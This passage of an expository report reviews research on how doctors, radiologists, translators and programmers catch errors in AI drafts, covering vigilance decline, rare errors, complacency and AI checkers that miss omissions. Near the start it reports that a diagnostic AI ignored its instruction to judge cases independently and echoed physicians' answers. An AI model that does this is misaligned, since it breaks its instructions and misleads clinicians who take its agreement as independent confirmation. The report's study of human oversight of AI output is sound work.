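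Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who judged first scored 75% on their initial answers, without AI, and 82% after seeing its analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for judging first to an eight-point advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

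The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician who moved towards its answer usually did better. The researchers didn't plant any errors in its analysis. The trial is therefore good evidence that a strong AI can help in either order, but it doesn't show which order better protects against a bad draft.

The study also didn't isolate the effect of order, because the AI gave different advice in the two groups. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases where physicians had pasted in their answers, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen any answers, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

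The AI was anchoring on the physicians' answers. This makes its second opinion less useful and could make it misleading, because a physician may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Running the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's answers would avoid the problem, and the physician could still judge first if the software hid the result until the physician had answered.

### Experts still change correct answers

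Judging first doesn't prevent experts from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. The CORA physicians all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but when the AI was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. In Pesapane's experiment, breast radiologists went along with wrong categories about equally often whether they saw them before or after deciding.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first scored lower on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases (8%) after seeing the AI's analysis, and higher in 52. All but one of the declines were a single point out of four, so few can have been complete reversals of a correct diagnosis.

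Experts who judge first also keep many wrong answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts whose first answer was wrong accepted helpful advice about 61% of the time, close to the 64% in the CORA study. Attachment to a first diagnosis is also one proposed reason that access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores in the 2024 trial. But Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test this explanation or alternatives such as poor prompting.

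Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the 2024 trial and found a clear improvement, which they attribute to their customised system. That may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

What happens after the first judgement may matter as much as making one. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 Chinese physicians all diagnosed ten written cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. The groups differed only in what the software displayed about responsibility.

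| What the software told physicians about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders where physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Reminding physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no message. Telling them they were fully responsible for every case had no apparent effect. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method also can't catch errors that the physician and the AI share, because the software moved to the next case when their diagnoses matched.

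### Time and what users prefer

Judging first seems to add little time when the task is short. Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to slow the radiologists down, but found no clear difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, 57 seconds longer than those who saw the AI first. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

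Experts' preferences are a bigger obstacle to judging first. The veterinary radiologists who judged first rated the AI an average of 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group, even though both groups took about the same time. One of them said the tool could raise productivity if it put its findings into a report for the radiologist to edit, which would mean seeing the draft first.

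In the carbohydrate experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the questions it got wrong. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were happier with either order, and at least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been more enthusiastic than most physicians.

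Programmers, too, tend to prefer seeing the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed two pull requests with an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems, while for the other it only answered the developer's questions. The researchers chose this second mode partly to avoid the narrowed attention that Tufano and colleagues had found.

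The developers generally preferred to start with the AI's review, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well. One worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. This developer suggested having the AI first summarise what the code does, then list problems only after the developer had looked for them.

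This compromise is appealing because a reviewer may need help with unfamiliar code before she can judge it. A summary can still mislead her about what the code does, but it doesn't tell her which lines to worry about. The study can't show whether the compromise would work, because the researchers interviewed the developers about their experience and didn't count the errors they caught.

### Judging first when the draft is a whole document

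In the experiments with clinicians, participants gave short answers, such as a diagnosis or a list of findings. Judging first takes much longer when the draft is a whole clinical note or legal brief. A doctor who writes the full note before opening the AI's version loses the time the draft was supposed to save.

A doctor could write down the main points before opening the draft, such as the diagnosis, any change of medication and what should happen next. This might take her half a minute, and it would record her judgement before the AI could influence it. She could also see at once if the draft left out a drug on her list. None of these experiments tested such a list, and it would help only with the points on it. If she had written down only the diagnosis and the drugs, she could still sign a note with an invented allergy.

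## Does checking weaken with time and as errors become rare?

An expert who judges first, or reads each draft carefully, has to keep doing so after hundreds of drafts that turned out to be fine. Laboratory experiments give good reason to doubt that people will. Participants missed more as a session went on, when an automatic system had behaved consistently for a while, and when what they were looking for was rare.

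There is much less evidence that experts check AI drafts less carefully after months of use. Some studies have found that doctors accept more of the AI's text over time, but the researchers didn't count the errors, so the reason may be that the drafts improved.

Fatigue, growing trust and the rarity of errors call for different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reader, but it doesn't change how often errors occur.

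### Fatigue within a session

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and observers spent up to two hours watching for an occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

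Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or prevented the decline in vigilance. Urging the observers to pay attention had no effect, which suggests that managers' reminders to check drafts carefully may not help either.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or they may see the difference as clearly as before but want to be surer before reporting it. They may also stop looking at the dial for a while. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite mostly point to lapses of attention and greater caution about reporting. The equivalent of this caution in editing would be a doctor who notices an odd dose at the end of the day but no longer thinks it worth looking up.

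The clock test resembles editing only loosely, because a double step is over in a moment, whereas a draft stays on the screen and the editor can reread it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tests and screening images, which remain until the radiologist moves on. The test is a good reason to take breaks during a long batch of drafts, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly an editor's catch rate falls.

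### Trust in consistent automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

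After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. Both groups had been working for the same length of time, so fatigue alone can't explain the difference. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

This experiment is closer to everyday editing than the clock test, because a doctor who signs notes between patients also has other work to attend to. An AI scribe that performs about equally well every day is like the system with constant reliability. But the experiment lasted only two hours, so it doesn't show that trust keeps growing over months. The Romanian survey, in which clinicians who trusted AI more said they checked less, can't show that either, because it collected answers at only one point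 in time.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a lack of viewing time doesn't explain the misses. Some misses were probably hasty answers, since people in a later experiment caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response.

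Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer.

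| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled for further tests | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during ordinary work. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but its direction fits the idea that people demand stronger evidence when cancer is rare.

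The radiologists knew that the second round was a test, which may have changed how they read. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they think a real patient is involved, which would make the effect of rarity look smaller. But radiologists in a test also know that someone will score their answers, and they have no waiting list, so the gap of 18 percentage points may not be due to rarity alone.

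Of these experiments, the mammography study is the best guide to editing, because the readers were experts doing real work and the images stayed in view. Editing is harder in one respect, because an error in a clinical note could be a wrong dose, an invented allergy or a missing diagnosis, whereas a breast radiologist is looking for signs of one disease.

A particular kind of error can be extremely rare even when errors as a whole are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't professionals, but a doctor who corrects a clumsy sentence in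 every second note could be just as unprepared for a wrong blood group in one note in a thousand.

When targets become rare, people can also start to count more things as targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines how feedback affects both this tendency and the tendency to miss rare targets. If editors start to count more things as errors, they might make as many changes to good drafts as they did to bad ones, but correct smaller and smaller faults.

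### Physicians who kept more AI notes

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, is the most detailed report of change over months. It covers 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network from May 2024 to November 2025, as the network gave them access to Abridge's ambient scribe at different times.

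| Change since the first month of access | Months 2–5 | Months 6–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of keeping an AI note | +4.5 points | +11.5 points |
| Share of AI text accepted unedited | +4.0 points | +10.8 points |

These numbers probably don't measure a change in editing, though Aslim and colleagues interpret them as "deepening reliance" by physicians who have learned to work with the scribe. A sceptic might instead take them as evidence of rubber-stamping.

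The paper's graphs show that physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the text from the start, with little change afterwards. But the reported increase for primary care physicians by months 6 to 12 is 30.5 percentage points, which is impossible if they began at 80%, since acceptance would then exceed 100%.

The calculation seems to include months before physicians had the scribe, when they could not accept any text. It has 27,639 observations, the same number as the paper's comparison of the periods before and after access. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from physicians starting to use the scribe.

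The same problem affects the figures for keeping notes. In one place the paper defines experience as time since first use, and in another as time since access. If the clock starts at access, a physician who first tries the scribe in month five will appear to keep more notes with experience, even if she always edits with the same care. Late starts were common, since only 56% of physicians used the scribe in their first month, while nearly all had used it by month 14. The paper also varies its definition of a kept note, from a yes-or-no measure to a share of notes.

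The time physicians spent writing notes is a more useful clue. It fell after they got access, and fell further after the first three months. They also saw five or six more patients a month. They may have been reading the drafts less carefully to make room for the extra appointments, or they may just have been typing less. We can't tell which, because the study didn't measure errors.

### Steady editing times in Sweden

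Clinicians at a Swedish healthcare company showed no such trend. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, 2026) analysed notes that 1,295 clinicians had edited in a scribe made by Tandem Health. Some of the study's contributors work for Tandem, but the statistician does not.

The median editing time was 93 seconds overall. It was 84.0 seconds across each clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds in the later period. The share of notes with no recorded edits was also stable, at 42.4% and then 41.2%.

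This is some evidence against a rapid decline in effort, but editing time is a poor measure of checking. The researchers measured the time between a clinician's first and last changes to a note. A doctor who reads the draft for two minutes and then corrects one digit has an editing time close to zero. One who changes the first line, takes a phone call and then changes the last line could have an editing time of ten minutes. Clinicians could therefore have read less carefully without any change in the median editing time.

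Nobody knows what happened to the unedited notes either. Clinicians may have signed them as they were, corrected them later in the patient's record, or thrown them away. The clinicians had received about five hours of training, and the software required a review period before they could transfer a note. A hospital without these measures might see a different trend.

### Radiologists who accepted more drafts

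The experiment by Hong and colleagues, described in Radiology Business, is easier to interpret because it took place under controlled conditions. According to *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches and edited AI drafts for them. The share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

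Better drafts probably don't explain the rise in acceptance, because the researchers presumably used the same version of the AI throughout. Easier cases could explain part of it. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. For easier cases alone to explain the 5.6-point rise, though, the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 percentage points between the first batch and the last.

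So the radiologists themselves probably changed. They may have begun to overlook errors, or stopped rewriting correct sentences that weren't in their own style. Practice with the software could also account for much of the time saved. Hong and colleagues caution that accepting more drafts didn't necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. The X-rays also came from a public collection, so no patient's care depended on the reports.

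### Telling weaker checking from better drafts

A rise in acceptance over several months has at least three plausible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| If acceptance rose because | Errors in the unedited drafts | Catch rate for the same kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts checked less | No change | Falls, including for serious errors |
| Drafts improved | Fewer | No change |
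| Experts learned where to look | No change | Holds or rises for serious errors, falls for trivial ones |

Drafts can improve because the vendor releases a new model or because doctors change how they talk. A doctor who knows that the AI scribe can't see her examine a knee may start saying "no swelling" aloud. Doctors who have learned where errors are likely might also skim the patient's history, which the scribe usually gets right, and slow down at the medication list. In either case, doctors could safely spend less time editing.

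To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need recordings, unedited drafts and signed notes from the same doctors in, say, their first and twelfth months. Auditors who didn't know the month could count the errors in the drafts and the signed notes and sort them by type and severity. Vendors already have much of this material but may not keep it for long. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the scribe's recordings and transcripts were available for only 30 days, so an audit has to begin before the doctors have had time to change their habits.

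### One caught error in twelve days

Experts are badly placed to notice a decline in their own checking, because they rarely find out about the errors they miss. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day, 1% of them contain a serious error, and she catches 40% of those errors. The average time between catches is

1 / (20 × 0.01 × 0.4) = 12.5 working days

In that time she reads 250 drafts, of which two or three contain a serious error. She catches one and signs the rest. To her, 249 of the 250 drafts were fine, so the AI seems to be wrong about 0.4% of the time rather than 1%.

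If she starts to check less and her catch rate falls to 20%, she will find an error every 25 days instead. She would see the same thing if the AI had become twice as reliable, so she might reasonably check even less.

Counting her catches wouldn't help much in detecting a decline. Over 60 working days she should find about five errors at her old catch rate and two or three at the new one. But if errors occur at random, she would find two or fewer in about one such period in seven even with no change in her checking.

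Reviewers get feedback much more often when the AI makes more mistakes. Hong told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that 15% to 20% of AI-generated radiology reports contain invented or unsupported statements. At 15%, a radiologist who reviewed 20 drafts a day and caught 40% of the faulty ones would find at least one faulty draft on most days. But many of those statements would be minor, and finding them might not keep her alert to a rare but dangerous omission.

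Feedback may also help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people miss fewer of them, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was a short period in which targets were frequent and people got feedback on each answer, though it also led to more false alarms. This result is one argument for planting errors in drafts.

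### Less effort with a better AI

Experts may also check less just because their AI is better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the experiment with management consultants, tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He asked 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 CVs and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them.

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and followed its recommendations more often. They judged CVs less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI, who stayed more involved and improved with practice. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

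The recruiters' loss of effort more than cancelled out the advantage of a better AI. But they were using the AI's recommendations to choose between applicants, not correcting a document it had written. A lawyer who has to sign a brief and answer for it in court might behave differently.

Radiologists, too, seem to adjust their effort to what the AI finds. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays that 11 radiologists read over four months in late 2021. They could see an AI's results for two of those months. When the AI detected nothing, they took an average of 10.8 seconds with its results and 13.1 seconds without them. When it detected an abnormality, they took about the same time with its results (18.6 seconds) as without them (18.4 seconds). The radiologists therefore saved time on the images where no mark would draw their attention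 to an abnormality the AI had missed. The timing data don't show whether they missed more abnormalities as a result.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better AI. Suppose an expert edits drafts with 100 errors and catches 40, leaving 60. A new model then halves the number of errors to 50. Even if she stops checking completely, fewer errors will remain than before. Complacency does the most harm where experts used to check well. If an expert used to catch 80 of the 100 errors and leave 20, more errors will remain with the new model than before if her catch rate drops below 60%.

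### Fewer errors, but harder ones

That calculation assumes that the new model's errors are as easy to catch and as harmful as the old model's. They could well be harder to catch. Yamada's translation students had more trouble correcting the newer, more fluent machine translations, and readers have less reason to be suspicious of a system that seldom makes clumsy mistakes. But a better model may also make fewer subtle errors. Studies of different models usually also differ in their tasks and reviewers, so a fair test would give similar experts drafts of the same documents from an older and a newer model and compare how many of each model's errors they caught.

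Automatic filters more predictably leave errors that are harder to catch. Abridge's scribe checks each note against the transcript and tries to correct or remove unsupported claims before the doctor sees it. The filter detects 97% of invented content on the company's own benchmark, which Aslim and colleagues cite. Such a filter looks for claims that the transcript doesn't support, so it doesn't catch omissions.

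In a hypothetical batch of notes, 60 errors are invented content and 40 are omissions. A doctor who catches 60% of the inventions and 20% of the omissions finds 44 of the 100 errors. If a filter first removes 97% of the inventions, about 42 errors reach her, nearly all of them omissions, and she catches about nine. Her catch rate falls from 44% to 22% even though she checks just as carefully, and the signed notes contain about 33 errors instead of 56.

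## Do source links, explanations and a second AI help experts find errors?

Abridge's filter corrects a note before the doctor opens it. Other aids don't change the draft but are meant to make its errors easier to find. They link each sentence to its source, explain the AI's reasoning, mark doubtful passages, or use a second AI to check the draft.

Of the three aids, a second AI is the most effective at finding false statements, and in one test it found more planted errors than junior radiologists did. There is much less evidence that any of the aids improves the documents experts sign. Missing content is the hardest to find. In a 2026 benchmark of clinical notes, the best AI checkers flagged only a quarter to just over a third of the notes that lacked a fact from the consultation.

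### Links from each sentence to its source

Some drafting tools link each sentence to the passage it came from. A doctor who doubts a dose can click on the sentence and read what she said, without searching a 15-minute transcript. Links should also help her notice an invented examination, because no passage will describe it.

Source links can't reveal missing content, because every link starts from a sentence in the draft. If a patient said she had stopped taking a drug and the note leaves this out, the doctor could check every link, find every sentence correct and still sign an incomplete note. A tool could instead mark the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use, but much of a consultation is greetings and repetition, so the doctor would have a lot to read.

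A link can also make a wrong sentence more convincing, as happened in the CORA study when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

There seems to be no clinical trial of source links on their own. The trial with law students compared whole products, so it can't isolate the effect of links either. In the closest experiment, *HoT* (2025), people judged whether an AI had correctly answered arithmetic and reading questions. When highlights connected facts in the answer to the same facts in the question, people took about 47 seconds per decision instead of 62, but they were also more likely to accept an answer. If doctors react in the same way, links will save them time on correct drafts but may make them miss some errors in faulty ones.

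Marking where a sentence disagrees with its source may work better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which such marks reduced people's overreliance on AI. But the marks are reliable only if the software detects the disagreements correctly.

### Explanations

An explanation should let an expert spot a faulty step, such as a diagnosis based on a finding that isn't in the image. But the explanation usually comes from the same model that gave the answer, and models can often generate a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

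*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 made the errors in this material itself; the researchers did not insert them.

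| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. The figure for step-by-step reasoning also comes from only four cases, and GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats.

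Part of the 12-point gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format kept an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

The result for the list of five is more worrying, because radiologists usually agreed with the first diagnosis listed even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which makes physicians less likely to consider other diagnoses. The list of diagnoses in a draft note could have the same effect.

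Explanations also did little to help clinicians when an AI was deliberately biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when it came with a heatmap over the chest X-ray. The difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps seemed far more useful in the mammography experiment by Pesapane's team, but the AI's errors there were artificial.

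### Marks on doubtful passages

A language model calculates a probability for every word it writes, and software can highlight the words with low probabilities. This is meant to get the expert to check those words most carefully. However, the probabilities partly reflect phrasing. A model may give "begin" a low probability because "start" would mean the same, and give a high probability to a common dose that the doctor never mentioned.

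*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlighting with 30 programmers who used an AI to complete their code. Highlighting the least probable pieces of code was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the pieces that a programmer would probably change was more useful, but it requires a separate model to predict the changes.

The results for speech recognition, the first step in an ambient scribe, were similar. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), participants improved transcripts by about the same amount whether or not doubtful words were marked. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they came to ignore them.

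Professional translators seem to have benefited more. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed negation or a changed number. Eighteen translators saw suspicious passages highlighted, and they corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors than the six who saw no highlights.

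Between about half and four fifths of the text the translators changed was not highlighted, depending on the language and the type of highlight. Some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence after noticing errors the software had missed. Most didn't think the highlights had helped them find errors.

Translators working into Italian edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch edited a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest culture may play a role, but differences between individuals seem at least as likely. Only three translators per language worked without highlights, so a couple of unusually careful or careless people could account for much of the difference.

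### Marks on what the draft leaves out

All of these marks are on text in the draft, so they can't show what is missing from it. To address this, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, also mark the source. An AI rates how important each sentence of the patient's record or transcript is and checks whether the summary covers it. The software then highlights source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary, as well as summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support.

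Three clinicians from the research team completed 75 reviews of AI-written summaries, 37 of them with these marks. In each review, they highlighted anything important missing from the summary and then edited the summary. GPT-5 had listed the true omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the marks.

The paper's main result is that "coverage" of the omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. An omission counts as covered if either the clinician or the software highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored the software's highlight. When clinicians had the software's highlights, they themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

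The published averages also allow a rough comparison of what they found inside and outside the marks.

| Omissions | Share the clinicians highlighted |
|---|---|
| Marked by the software | about 67% |
| Not marked by the software | about 52% |
| In reviews without any marks | 50% |

The clinicians therefore passed over about a third of the omissions that the software had correctly marked. They may have had too many marks to take each one seriously, since only 17.7% matched an omission on GPT-5's list. The clinicians' own highlights matched the list even less often, though, so the list may have been too short. But they found about as many of the unmarked omissions as expected without help, which is mildly reassuring, although those omissions may have been easier or harder to find than the rest.

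The marks don't seem to have improved the edited summaries. According to an automatic check by GPT-5, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both conditions. The clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences that the software had marked and 58% of those it hadn't. A clinician who notices an error because of a mark still has to believe the mark and fix the text.

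Long records are also a problem. To meet its safety target on summaries of hospital stays, the current version of CARE has to highlight 62% of the sentences in the record, so many that a doctor might as well read it all.

### AI critics for code

A second AI can also write criticisms of a draft. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested it on subtle bugs that paid contractors had planted (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

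CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial faults. When contractors started from its comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues also added little to GPT-4's reviews.

OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers who saw no criticism. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% excludes answers in which it reported no problem. Some reviewers may also have lowered ratings because of confident but mistaken criticism.

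### AI proofreaders for radiology reports

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 Chinese reports, half of which contained planted errors. The model found 60.9% of the 64 errors when given only instructions, and 84.4% when also given six example reports. Two junior radiologists found 51.6% and 53.1%, and more experienced radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%.

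The team then ran the model on 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed. It found 117 genuine errors, and 56.5% of its alarms were correct. That works out at about 90 false alarms, or one for every nine reports. A radiologist could probably tolerate that rate if each false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss.

RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a larger test, in which GPT-4 and a specially trained version of Llama 3 checked 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. The test counted a report as flagged only if both models found an error, which happened in 606 reports. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64, almost a third of those reviewed, so the rate of false alarms depends on which radiologist judges the reports.

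Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it lets through every error that at least one model misses. The 606 alarms can't show how many errors got through. The specially trained model also learned from errors that GPT-4 made up, and RSNA's *Fine-tuned LLMs Boost Error Detection in Radiology Reports* (2025) acknowledges that these may be simpler than real ones.

These proofreaders read the text of a report without seeing the X-ray. They can detect when the report places a fracture on the left in one section and on the right in another. DeepSeek-R1 found all the critical omissions in its test, but these included findings that the radiologist described in the body of the report and left out of the conclusion. If a radiologist overlooks a lung nodule, the report contains no contradiction for a proofreader to find.

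### Why AI checkers overlook missing content

AI checkers for clinical notes usually compare the draft with the transcript or the patient's record, which works well for catching wrong content. In one test cited in the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a different result for missing content in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study to the census. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of an AI checker then scored the notes against the transcript.

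The first test measured how often the checker scored a faulty note below its correct counterpart, which would happen half the time by chance. The checker's eight versions did this in 79–94% of pairs where the faulty note contained wrong content, but in only 50–63% of pairs where it was missing content. Two of the versions, run on a Gemini model, had the same weakness.

In practice, a checker has only one note and no correct copy to compare it with. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with missing content and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags are almost no help in identifying incomplete notes. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the checker flagged about 40% of the notes with missing content, but also about a third of the complete ones. Asking eight times and combining the answers didn't solve the problem either.

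Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The model then answers dozens of specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the allergy to clindamycin.

| Method | Notes with missing content flagged | Complete notes flagged |
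|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary checker on the pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on critical facts, flagging 39.7% and 58.9% of the notes that lacked one. The method with separate checks costs about ten times as much per note, but it identifies the missing fact. The single request returns only a score, so the doctor has to find what is missing.

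If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, then at the rates in the table, the separate checks would flag about 25 of the incomplete notes and 24 complete ones. The single request would flag about 37 incomplete notes and 56 complete ones. With either method, well over half of the incomplete notes would reach the doctor without a warning.

The rates may also differ for real notes. When the researchers ran the single request on notes from their census, it flagged about 44% of those with no verified error. Some of these may have had gaps that didn't meet the census's strict criteria, but a clinic would still have to adjust the threshold before using the method.

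People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, which is one of the few direct catch rates for experts editing AI drafts. They caught missing content about as often as false statements, but messages to patients are much shorter than most clinical notes, where missing content may be harder to notice.

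### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If the expert corrects every error that the AI checker flags, then

errors left = all errors × share the AI misses × share of those that the expert also misses

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and the AI checker and the expert each miss 40 of them when they work alone.

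| How their misses are related | Share of the AI's 40 misses that the expert also misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 16 |
| Partly shared | 70% | 28 |
| Identical | 100% | 40 |

Each checker catches 60% of the errors in every row, yet the number of errors left varies from 16 to 40. In the last row, the second checker catches no errors that the first missed. A hospital therefore can't predict how well two checkers will do together by measuring each one separately.

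The two methods in the missing-content study provide a real example of overlapping misses. The researchers counted the consultations in which each method flagged at least one of the incomplete notes. Of 112 consultations, both methods did so in 52, only the single request did in 25, only the separate checks did in seven, and neither did in 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have failed in about 17. Adding the separate checks to the single request gained seven consultations, compared with about 18 if the misses had been independent.

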